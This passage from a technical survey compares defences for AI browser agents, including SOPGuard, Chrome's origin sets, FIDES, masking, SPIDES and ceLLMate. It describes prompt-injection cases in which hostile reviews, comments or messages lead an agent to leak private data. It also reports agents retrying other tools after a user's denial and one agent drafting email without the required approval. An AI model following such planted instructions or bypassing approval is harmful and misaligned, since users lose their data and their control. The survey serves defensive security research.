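Search has its own condition because the results come from many sites at once and the query can carry data out. Taken literally, the rule also stops the agent from opening any of the pages it finds, because the results put several origins into *S*. The agent can still answer from the snippets.

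Suppose the user wants the price of a laptop at two shops copied into her notes site. *S* is empty at first, so the agent may open the first shop, and *S* becomes {shop 1}. The request to the second shop fails, because *S* is not {shop 2}. If she attaches the second shop's page herself, *S* becomes {shop 1, shop 2}. The agent can then say which shop is cheaper, but it can't open the notes site. The rule has blocked a harmless task involving only public prices and her own notes.

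In the Instagram attack, by contrast, everything the agent reads comes from Instagram, so *S* = {Instagram} throughout. The rule stops the agent from sending snippets of the user's messages to the attacker's server, but it permits requests to Instagram, so the agent could still send the snippets through Instagram's chat. Similarly, a malicious review in a shop could lead the agent to place an order there.

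The rule also permits a version of the chat leak. Text that the user types has no origin, so it adds nothing to *S*. If the user tells the agent about an illness and then asks it to summarise an attacker's page, *S* contains only the attacker's origin, and the rule lets the agent send requests there with the user's words in the URL. The rule would have blocked the demonstration that Trail of Bits published, because the instructions were in a gist and the data went to a different site, but it doesn't stop an attacker who uses the same site for both.

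A redirect can make a reply come from a different origin than the one the agent requested. In the simplest exploit from the Comet audit, the agent requested a fragment of text from the attacker's site and was redirected to the user's Gmail messages. If the software records where the reply came from, *S* gains Gmail's origin and the agent can't send the mail anywhere. If it records only the requested address, *S* doesn't change and the theft succeeds.

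A user could follow this rule by starting a new chat for each site, but she would have to copy information between chats herself, which is the work she wanted the agent to do.

### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to permit more. It records which origins each piece of text came from, and it checks the text that the agent is about to write instead of everything in the chat. The record is a label database kept alongside the conversation. Each entry has the form

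*e* = (id, *d*, *O*, *J*)

where *d* is a piece of text, *O* is the set of origins it came from, and *J* lists the earlier entries from which the agent derived it. SOPGuard works in four steps:

1. **Labelling.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin. A friend's email becomes (1, text of the email, {mail site}, ∅).
2. **Propagation.** When the agent produces something new from labelled text, SOPGuard gives the result the labels of everything that went into it. The address taken from the email becomes (2, the address, {mail site}, {1}).
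3. **Detection.** Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels. If any label differs from the page's origin, it stops the write.
4. **Confirmation.** A pop-up names the origins involved and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny.

For a result with several sources, propagation takes the union of their labels:

*O* = ⋃ *O*ⱼ for all *j* in *J*

The difference between the two laptop prices would therefore have the labels of both shops, even though neither page contained that number. When the agent writes it into the notes site, SOPGuard warns the user, who can approve with a click or two and complete the task that the Trail of Bits rule blocks.

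The difficult part is finding *J*. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify the entries it used. If SOPGuard assumed that every new text depends on everything in the conversation, a user who had asked about her mail in the morning would get a warning for each comment the agent wrote in the afternoon.

Wang and colleagues tested the model's answers on conversations with between 2 and 10 origins, with 100 cases at each of five sizes. Human annotators worked out the correct set of labels *O*, and the score compared it with the predicted set *O*′:

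|*O* ∩ *O*′| / |*O* ∪ *O*′|

If a text came from two shops and the model named only one, the score would be 1/2. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every size. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored somewhat lower but stayed above 0.9 with up to 8 origins.

Some labeling mistakes have no effect. If the model omits one of the two shops, the other shop's label still differs from the notes site's origin, so the warning still appears. A mistake matters for security when the model labels text from another origin as coming from the page it is writing to, because then no warning appears.

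An attacker can try to cause that mistake, since the model that assigns the labels also reads the attacker's page. Wang and colleagues wrote hostile text that asked for the user's data and also tried to make the model attribute that data to the current page. Hand-written versions hardly raised the violation rate over 100 test cases. Automatically refined versions raised it slightly and needed many more attempts. One reason for the small effect is that the database often already contains the stolen text, and SOPGuard then takes the label from there instead of using the model. The result is encouraging, but Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences whose original evaluations had also been encouraging.

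SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00 on SOPBench's standard attacks and on its framed pages. A write that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so the zero means the agent never moved the data without a warning. It doesn't measure how often a real user would have clicked Approve.

The result of zero for framed pages is also hard to reconcile with the implementation the paper describes, which labels each read with the origin of the current web page. Text from a framed inbox would then get the outer page's label and pass the check. The software must also separate the frames in some way to produce that result.

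SOPGuard increased running time by between 2.07% and 5.79%. The smallest increase raised the average time per task from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds, and the largest from 54.9 to 58.1 seconds. Success rates on four sets of tasks didn't differ significantly from those of the unprotected browser, although five runs per comparison could be too few to detect a small drop. The extra model calls also cost money. The interruptions may be a bigger drawback, and neither running time nor success rates measure them. SOPGuard compares origins without considering what the user asked for, so it warns her even when she asked the agent to copy the address into the shop's form.

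SOPGuard's check runs when the agent uses a tool to put text into a page, such as by filling in a field. Several of the attacks described earlier put the data into a URL instead. Opening a URL writes nothing into a page, so the check doesn't run, and a browser with SOPGuard would need a second check for those attacks.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's design for Chrome restricts which sites the agent can use for a task but lets it move data between those sites. As Parker describes it, the browser keeps two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones.

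The planner, the model that chooses the next action, proposes origins, and a gating function decides whether they are relevant to the user's task. The gating function never receives page content, so instructions in a comment under an article can't reach it directly. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the article and a comment tells the agent to open the user's inbox. The gating function should refuse the mail site, which would prevent the agent from following the instruction.

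With *r* read-only and *w* read-writable origins, each writable site can receive data from every other site in the two sets. That gives

*w* × (*r* + *w* − 1)

possible flows from one site to another. For the laptop task, the two shops can be read-only and the notes site writable, which leaves 1 × (2 + 1 − 1) = 2 flows, both of them wanted. If all three sites are writable, there are 3 × 2 = 6, and a hostile review in one shop could lead the agent to paste the user's notes into the other.

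The second calculation is closer to what Chrome first implemented. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the initial version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. Google then launched the agent to users as auto browse on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google's *The new era of browsing* presents it as a way to delegate complex, multi-step tasks. It is unclear whether the read-only set has shipped since, so a developer mapping Chrome should not rely on it.

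Chrome also limits how the agent moves between sites. Before the planner can open a new origin, a separate model checks whether the origin is relevant, using only a description of the proposed action. The same model checks an origin when a page redirects the browser there. Model-written URLs could carry private data, so ordinary code restricts them to known, public ones.

Whether a site is relevant to the task remains a matter of judgement. An attacker could register a domain name that sounds useful, such as one for a laptop comparison site, and a model that is given only the name and the proposed action might approve it. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break through these boundaries.

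Some actions need the user's confirmation even on an approved site. Chrome asks before the agent opens a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank or medical portal, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to pause before it pays for something or sends a message. The sets don't stop the Instagram attack, because the agent may write on Instagram once it is a writable origin. The pause before sending a message might stop it, and so might two other layers of Chrome's design. A model called the User Alignment Critic vetoes proposed actions that don't serve the user's goal, and a classifier checks each page for prompt injection. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything.

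### OpenAI's check on outgoing addresses

OpenAI's main published measure, Safe Url, checks that an address is already public before the agent opens it automatically. OpenAI also applied it to page visits and bookmarks in its since-discontinued Atlas browser. When opening an address would send out information from the conversation, the software can show the user that information and ask for confirmation.

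This check catches the leak that the chat-wide origin rule permits. A public index is unlikely to contain an address on the attacker's site that includes the name of the user's illness, even if the agent is reading that site. The check does not cover text that the agent types into a form or sends as a message.

It also interferes with some ordinary tasks. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a user in London who wants to find a car. ChatGPT offers her a link to a car search service, and the link is useful because it contains her location, which also tells the service where she lives. Some websites opt out of being catalogued by OpenAI, and ChatGPT then requires confirmation for every link to them. As a result, the user may get more warnings about a small site that has opted out than about a large one that records everything.

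OpenAI takes a similar approach to the small applications that ChatGPT can build and run. They run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

### How carefully people approve

SOPGuard, Chrome and OpenAI all rely on the user to approve transfers that their rules can't settle, so their protection in these cases depends on how carefully the user reviews each request.

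Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions served the assigned tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

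One group decided on every action separately. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, then received prompts only for actions whose rule was "ask". The table shows each group's approval rates for some of the actions that nobody had requested.

| Unrequested action | Prompt for every action | Prompt under a standing "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
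| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |
| All seven actions | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Some of these approvals are reasonable, such as the one for a harmless call to the airport. If that call is excluded, the rate in the first group falls to 66 of 204, or 32%. The approvals for private messages and bank transactions matter more for an agent in a logged-in browser, because they allow CTX_IN transfers that the task didn't need.

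The second group's rate is more surprising. People who chose "never" got no prompt, so those who did get one may have been more permissive from the start. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because of all 245 unrequested actions in this group, prompted or not, 148 (60%) went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer. Users might also postpone most decisions if a browser let them choose in advance which sites may exchange data.

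The study is limited because nobody's money or mail was at stake, sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and the extra actions came from a script rather than an attacker. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. None of the prompts warned about data passing between two websites. If people approved SOPGuard's warnings at the first group's rate, about four in ten of the leaks it detects would go ahead. However, a warning that names an unfamiliar site might make people more careful.

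Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Hyrax reports a more telling test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automatic classifier stopped 937. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax gives these figures second-hand, and Anthropic, which makes the classifier, used such comparisons to justify replacing manual approval as the default.

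In Yan's study, the group that decided on every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Two likely reasons are that each person in that group answered only 18 prompts and that the prompts were in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched the prompts off or otherwise approved everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

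Software professionals behave similarly. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. They knew what the commands could do, so training users better is unlikely to solve the problem.

A good confirmation prompt for a cross-site transfer would therefore appear rarely and show the data being sent. OpenAI's confirmation shows what the agent would transmit. SOPGuard's pop-up names the two origins, which may be enough for a user to tell a shop from a public forum, but it doesn't show whether the agent is sending a delivery address or a card number. Trail of Bits suggests previews of the exact text that each tool passes to the model, which would reveal instructions that a page hides from human readers. It expects the previews to work for short texts but warns that people will accept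 long ones without reading them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents typically look for another path after a user denies a request. OpenAI's software tells the agent to do this. A well-behaved agent may find a better source, but an agent that is following hostile text may try to send the same data through a different tool. A refusal would work better if the software applied it to the data and its recipient rather than to a single tool call.

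Some products don't always ask for approval, even when the user has chosen a setting that requires it. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chat assistant to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred permission from their request. They couldn't switch this behaviour off without blocking the tool.

### Whether origin is the right unit

The three designs based on origin give different answers to the cases discussed so far.

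| Case | Chat-wide rule | SOPGuard | Agent Origin Sets, full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop prices from two shops go into a notes site | Blocked at the second shop | Allowed after a warning | Allowed if all three sites count as relevant |
| A comment under an article tells the agent to open the user's mail | Blocked | Allowed; a warning follows if the agent types the mail into another site | Blocked if the mail site counts as irrelevant |
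| A direct message has private snippets sent through the same site's chat | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed by the sets, though Chrome's other checks may stop it |

The main argument for using origin is that it already exists. Browsers have kept origins separate for decades, and web developers know how to work with that separation. Software can also read an origin from an address and compare it exactly, without interpreting any text that an attacker wrote. Trail of Bits prefers extending a proven principle to inventing a new one, which seems sound for attacks that move data from a logged-in site to a different one. Those include most of the thefts described earlier.

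The argument is weak because the same-origin policy that browsers enforce is a rule for scripts. To apply origins to an agent, a developer has to write new code that records where each piece of text came from, and some of the interfaces through which agents read pages don't expose a frame's origin. The same-origin policy also lets a site opt in to sharing its data with another site, so the site's operator decides once for all visitors. Agents have no such exception, so with SOPGuard each user has to decide every time.

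Legitimate tasks often cross origins. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping basket on another, and one of Google's examples for auto browse is comparing prices on airline and hotel websites. Wang and colleagues mention a user who wants her order details sent to a friend on Discord. Because a transfer between origins is often the purpose of the task, the transfer alone is weak evidence that something is wrong.

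Origins can also divide what a user regards as one site. `https://www.example.com` and `https://example.com` are different origins, so SOPGuard would warn her if the agent copied text from one to the other. After a few such warnings, she would learn to ignore the rest. Treating every host under one domain name as a single site would avoid these warnings, but it would also group unrelated people's pages together on services that give each customer their own host name.

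Harmful transfers within one origin are the harder objection, because no change to how origins are compared will detect them. Each of SOPBench's 50 pairs combines two different sites, so the benchmark can't measure how common such transfers are, and SOPGuard's zero is not evidence that it prevents them. None of the three origin checks stops the Instagram attack. Chrome's other layers might, but they depend on a model's judgement or the user's attention. To stop it with a firm rule, the software would need data showing that a stranger wrote one message, that the others are private, and who will be able to read the reply. The origin can't supply this, because it is the same for all the messages and the reply.

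## Rules based on labels attached to data

Information-flow control uses labels to record who could have written each piece of data and who may read it, which an origin can't show. The software labels data when it arrives, combines the labels when the agent combines the data, and checks the combined labels before the agent acts. Ordinary code does the checking, so the wording of a hostile comment can't change the result of the check.

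### How labels combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the idea a mathematical framework. According to *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022), this framework generalised military clearance levels. It has a set of security classes, a relation that defines when information may flow from one class to another, and an operator ⊕ that combines classes. If *a* has class *A* and *b* has class *B*, anything that includes information from both has class *A* ⊕ *B* (*Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Purdue University lecture slides). For example, a report that quotes a secret document and a public one is secret.

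An agent needs labels for two properties. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label lists who could have written it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine them in opposite ways:

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Suppose the user receives an email from Alice and a message from Bob, and the agent summarises them together. Only the user may read the summary, because neither sender has a right to read what the other wrote, but both could have influenced it. Adding a source can only shorten the list of permitted readers and lengthen the list of possible writers. Many designs reduce the integrity label to two values, trusted and untrusted, and one untrusted sentence makes the whole combination untrusted.

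Denning required the labels to form a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a unique lowest label at or above both and a unique highest label at or below both. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (2025) finds that many later works call this structure necessary without giving reasons. Costa and colleagues use only the upward combination, the lowest label at or above both.

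Labels follow copied data more reliably than they follow inferences. In an example from Purdue University, the program "if *x* = 1 then *y* := 1" copies nothing from *x*, but *y* may reveal the value of *x*. Similarly, an agent that opens a debt-advice site only when the user's bank balance is negative reveals something about her balance to the site. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean blocking nearly every tool call with a publicly visible effect once the agent had read anything private.

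### A planner that doesn't read strangers' text

Labels alone make an agent safe but not very useful. An agent's context combines everything it has read, so once it reads one email from a stranger, the whole context is untrusted and the software has to block any later purchase or message.

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent in two. A planner chooses the tool calls but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The planner handles the text through variables, which are names that stand for content it can't see. If the user asks the agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague, the work goes like this:

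1. The planner calls the mail tool. The software stores the emails in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The software stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable. The software fills in the summary and sends it.

A hostile email can spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty one. But it can't change the recipient or add a tool call, because no untrusted text influenced the planner's choices.

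The split doesn't record who may read the summary, so two later designs, CaMeL and FIDES, added labels. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL as separating trusted from untrusted context and enforcing rules derived from the trusted part about which steps run and where data goes. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop but labels every message, tool result and variable. It hides a tool result from the planner only if revealing it would make the context's label stricter, so the planner still sees other results directly.

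FIDES checks two policies before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if the call is trusted. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A developer can apply the first policy to only some of a call's arguments. For example, a messaging tool could require trusted data for the recipient but allow web search results in the text.

Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted text. For example, if the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of her emails proposes a meeting, the planner needs to know whether one does. FIDES lets the planner query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to true or false. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but a single bit is far too small to hold an instruction. The label records the answer's type, so a policy may accept a true-or-false answer from an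 untrusted source where it would reject free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
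| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Under attack, the unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. With label checks, neither agent carried out any, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. The excluded cases included attacks that only altered the text of an answer, so the zero count covers only policy violations, not every kind of harm. Without the checks, FIDES still allowed 21 attacks, because nothing stopped the planner from revealing a hidden email and acting on it.

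FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel, partly because GPT-4o handled variables badly. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models are now old, so the completion rates are weak evidence about current agents. Some failures were intentional. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks them, whatever the model, because an outsider may have written the file.

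### Why browsers need something more

FIDES relies on each tool returning labeled data and having a known effect. Mail tools meet both conditions because an email's headers identify its sender and recipients, and a tool that sends email does nothing else.

A web page comes with much less information. A shop's page may show the shop's own prices, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card, all from one origin. Zverev and colleagues point out that a single label for the whole page doesn't work, because "trusted" would let a review trigger a purchase and "untrusted" would make the user approve every purchase. Policies for the browser's tools are just as hard to write, since one policy for "click" would have to suit every effect a click can have.

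Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that control a computer. Their version plans the whole task before the agent sees any page. Meng and colleagues note that an attacker can still change buttons or menus so that the agent takes an unintended step that the plan allows. Planning without seeing the pages also suits tasks with a predictable sequence of steps, but not tasks that depend on what the page offers.

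### Masking what strangers wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that shows the planner a web page with a placeholder, such as "review 2", in place of each part that the page's owner can't vouch for. The agent can still see the menus, prices and buttons, and it can click a placeholder that is a link.

If the task depends on hidden text, the agent asks the quarantined model about one placeholder at a time. The agent has to choose the type of answer in advance: true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list of up to ten. The software discards any reply that doesn't fit. In the article example, the agent can summarise the article without the comments. If the user wants to know what readers thought, the agent can ask whether each comment is positive, negative or neutral,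 so a comment that says "open the user's inbox" can produce only one of those three words.

Someone has to mark which parts of a web page are untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues did this by hand for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, using 15 to 30 selectors per site. A selector is a short pattern that matches parts of a page, such as every element with the class "comment", so one selector can cover thousands of comments.

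In a test of 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, masking preserved the completion rates of three models. The median task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much as it did without masking, mainly because of the extra questions. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to read.

The restriction on answers was more noticeable in a test on GitLab. An agent that can receive only numbers, dates and options can't say what feature an issue requests or name a project's main contributor. Nikolić and colleagues added a fallback in which the quarantined model returns text that the user approves before the agent reads it. The agents then completed as many tasks as they had without masking, but their security depended on the user recognising a hostile sentence.

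Even with masking, an attacker can still supply wrong data. For example, if the agent has to find a certain repository among several whose descriptions it can't see, an attacker can write a description that makes the quarantined model identify the wrong repository as the match. The agent then carries out the intended action on that repository. Asking about each item separately limits the damage when many items count equally, since an attacker's review affects only its own rating, but it doesn't help when the agent has to choose one item.

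The software hides text based on who wrote it, so private data gets no special protection. The user's own card number stays visible, and nothing checks where the agent types it.

### SPIDES

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues designed later, combines masking with a record of who may read each piece of data. The user lists the sites whose operators she trusts. Those operators mark parts of their pages with an integrity label and a set of permitted readers, and anything inside a marked part inherits its label. SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as untrusted and public, even if the site labels it otherwise. The snapshots that the agent reads often merge several elements of a page into one, so Zverev and colleagues modified Playwright to record a label for every stretch of text.

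The context has a label too, written (*I*, *R*). *I* is either trusted or untrusted, and *R* is the set of permitted readers. At the start of a task, the context is trusted and public, so *R* contains the user and every website. When the agent reveals a piece of data, *I* becomes untrusted if the data is untrusted, and *R* keeps only the readers permitted for both the context and the data.

SPIDES hides a piece of data labelled (*I*, *R*) if and only if

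(*I*ctx = trusted ∧ *I* = untrusted) ∨ *R*ctx ⊈ *R*

where the subscript marks the context's own label. The formula means that SPIDES hides data whenever revealing it would make the context's label stricter. Once the context is untrusted, the agent sees further untrusted text directly, provided that the text isn't also private.

Before a tool call, SPIDES evaluates two policies:

- **Trusted action** holds if neither the context nor the input to the tool contains untrusted data.
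- **Permitted flow** holds if the target site is a permitted reader of both the context and any hidden data in the input.

A consequential action, such as a click on a listed site, must pass the trusted-action test. An action that only sends data, such as typing without submitting, must pass either that test or the permitted-flow test. If a call fails, SPIDES asks the user.

The shop page with the saved card, mentioned earlier, also lists earbuds for £79 and has a review containing an instruction for the agent to email an attacker. At first the agent sees the price and two placeholders, one for the review and one for the card's last digits. If it reveals the digits and then types them into a notes site that isn't among the permitted readers, the outcome depends on whether it has also revealed the review.

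| | Card revealed | Card and review revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Context label | (trusted, {user, shop}) | (untrusted, {user, shop}) |
| Trusted action | Holds | Fails |
| Permitted flow to the notes site | Fails | Fails |
| Type the digits into the notes site | Allowed | User must approve |
| Type the digits into the shop's page | Allowed | Allowed, since the shop may read them |
| Click "Buy" in the shop | Allowed | User must approve |

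The agent can reveal the card and the review in either order, because the combined label is the same.

In the middle column, SPIDES lets the digits go to the notes site, although the shop's label excludes that site. The reasoning is that no outsider influenced the agent, so the transfer must come from the user's request. She therefore doesn't have to approve the transfer when she wants to copy something private from one site to another. But a model can misunderstand her, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trusted. In the framed-page leak that Wang and colleagues measured, the agent copied private content into another site's text box with no attacker involved. If the operators of both pages had labelled the text as trusted, SPIDES would have allowed that transfer, while SOPGuard, which compares origins, would have warned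 the user.

SPIDES does better than SOPGuard on attacks within one site. In one test, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into her public profile. The address became public in all 25 runs with SOPGuard, which raised no warning, and in none of the 25 with SPIDES. After the agent has read the message, SPIDES still lets it type the address into the profile, because the social network is a permitted reader of the address. But the agent can't click "Save changes" without approval. This protection works only if the site doesn't save the address before that click.

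### The MicroNet comparison

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed imitation of the web with 28 sites and 470 pages, because earlier benchmarks had no labels and no harmless tasks that move data between sites. MicroNet has 56 attacks and 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. The hostile text appears on attackers' own sites, in posts on trusted sites and in embedded frames.

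In 50 of the attacks, the test software simulates the worst case by replacing the model's choice with the tool calls that the attacker wants as soon as the hostile instruction reaches the planner. The other six attacks supply false data instead of instructions, and the test software leaves the model's response unchanged. The table shows the lowest and highest results for five models, two from OpenAI (the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5). The rounded figures combine separate rates that Zverev and colleagues give for different kinds of task and attack.

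| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 58–96% | about 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | about 58–93% |
| Masking | 4.6–6.8% | about 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

All the successful attacks on masking used false data. Masking stopped every hostile instruction.

SOPGuard does much worse on MicroNet than on SOPBench, where it scored 0.00, but the two benchmarks test different things. Only 17 of MicroNet's 56 attacks send private data from one site to another, which is what SOPGuard is meant to detect. The other 39 leak data within a site or misuse the user's account. The comparison is good evidence that a rule about origins covers too few attacks, but it doesn't show that SOPGuard is bad at detecting leaks between sites.

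With three of the models, SPIDES completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, but it completed more with the two Claude Opus models. Part of the gain with Claude Opus 5.5 came from avoiding Anthropic's classifiers, a separate safety measure that sometimes blocked the unprotected agent when an attachment contained passwords or a phishing message. SPIDES hid those attachments from the model.

SPIDES interrupts users more often than SOPGuard, requiring an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task compared with 0.22. It also uses more computing, at an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly double the $0.17 to $0.66 for an unprotected agent. But SPIDES avoids some pointless warnings. In a task that compares a product's price on two sites, SOPGuard required approval in all 25 runs because the product's name moved between the sites, while SPIDES required it in only 4.

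The 0% result assumes correct labels for every element of every page and an ideal user, who refuses every request that an attacker caused and approves the rest. The same researchers created SPIDES and the benchmark, and they supplied the labels themselves. Under these assumptions, the policies guarantee the result unless the software has bugs, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Real users would let some attacks through. In Yan's permission study, people who decided on each action separately approved about 40% of the actions that nobody had requested.

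In the same test, Zverev and colleagues tried a variant that doesn't rely on approvals. It extends masking so that the quarantined model can write free text, which stays hidden from the planner. This variant also blocked every attack, but with Claude Sonnet 5 it completed about 72% of the tasks, compared with about 82% for SPIDES. Because the planner could never read the hidden text, it failed tasks that depended on what the text said. For users who approve requests without reading them, this variant is probably the safer choice.

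### Whether the assumptions hold

The guarantees depend on website operators labelling their pages. Zverev and colleagues compare this to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide, and it may take little work because few selectors are needed. OpenAI has asked site owners to add accessibility tags to help its Atlas browser, so operators already have a reason to annotate their pages for agents. But a shop that gains customers from reviews may not want to mark them as untrusted, and neither team reports that any operator has adopted its labels.

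Until operators label their pages, SPIDES doesn't protect the user on a site whether or not she puts it on her list. It treats unmarked content on a listed site as trusted and public, so if she lists an unlabelled shop, a stranger's review counts as trusted and her saved card counts as public. If she leaves the shop off the list, SPIDES treats all its text as untrusted, but it also treats her data there as public and clicks there as harmless to her account. A safer default for a listed site without labels would be to treat its text as untrusted and private, although she would then face far more requests for approval.

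Third parties could also write the labels. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab without GitLab's involvement by inserting marks as the pages passed through a proxy. They also had a language model propose selectors for untrusted elements, first removing all the text from the page so that a hostile comment couldn't influence the labelling. The table compares the model's selectors with labels made by hand, as shares of all the groups of elements that the model or the researchers marked as untrusted.

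| Site | Correctly marked | Marked unnecessarily | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

This is impressive for a model that saw only the skeleton of each page, but it isn't enough for a guarantee, since an attacker can choose to write in a part the model missed. One wrong label leaves the user relying again on the model's own resistance to attacks. In a separate GitLab test, Nikolić and colleagues deliberately left the issue description containing the attacks unmasked. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 17% with no defence and 0% with correct labels. The agent's instructions still included a warning about hostile text, which may explain the modest rate.

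SPIDES also assumes that the user has accounts only on listed sites. Many people have old accounts on forums and small shops that they would forget to list. On such a site, a hostile comment could lead the agent to click "Buy" or publish a post without requesting approval, because SPIDES assumes there is no account to misuse. The browser could reduce this risk by suggesting sites to add, based on saved passwords and cookies.

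The third assumption is that an origin describes a reader precisely enough. A social network is one origin, so SPIDES can't distinguish between a message to a friend, a reply to a stranger and a public post, which have very different readers. The check on the final click usually compensates for this when untrusted text has reached the context. But no check applies if the context is trusted, so an agent that confuses two people with the same first name can send a private message to the wrong one. FIDES can be more precise with email because its labels list individual people. Origins can also be too narrow, as they are for SOPGuard.

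### Limiting requests to the task

Meng and colleagues' ceLLMate restricts what the browser may send instead of labelling the data. Every click that changes something on a website's server eventually produces an HTTP request, the message a browser sends to ask a server for something. A request has a definite meaning, unlike a click. For example, one request to GitLab always means "add an SSH key", a credential that gives its holder access to the account's code.

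Each website needs an "agent sitemap", which translates its requests into named actions such as ViewCart and PlaceOrder. The operator, or someone else the user trusts, also writes a set of policies about these actions. ceLLMate then works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the user's task, but no web content, and predicts which sites the task needs. For each site it picks the smallest sufficient set of policies.
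2. The user sees the policies in plain language and confirms or corrects them.
3. A browser extension checks every request and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

If the user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50, the policies let it view the basket and place an order totaling $50 or less. A counter can limit the agent to one order; otherwise, two orders of $49 would both be allowed.

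This prevents mail theft through an article's comments without evaluating the comments. The task doesn't involve the mail site, so the extension blocks requests to it. The same check should stop the redirect from the Comet audit, because the extension inspects the request that actually goes to Gmail.

To test the extension, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote one. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, which included attempts to steal access tokens and delete a project. It slowed page loading by 7.25% to 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap.

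None of the 12 attacks used an action that the task had allowed. If the agent may comment on an issue, ceLLMate doesn't examine the comment, so a hostile issue could make the agent paste private code into a comment. The extension also doesn't protect what the user has typed into the chat if she sends the agent to an attacker's page, because her task permits requests to that page. In the direct-message attack, a request to summarise her messages wouldn't permit the agent to edit her profile, but a request to reply to them would permit a reply that contained her secrets.

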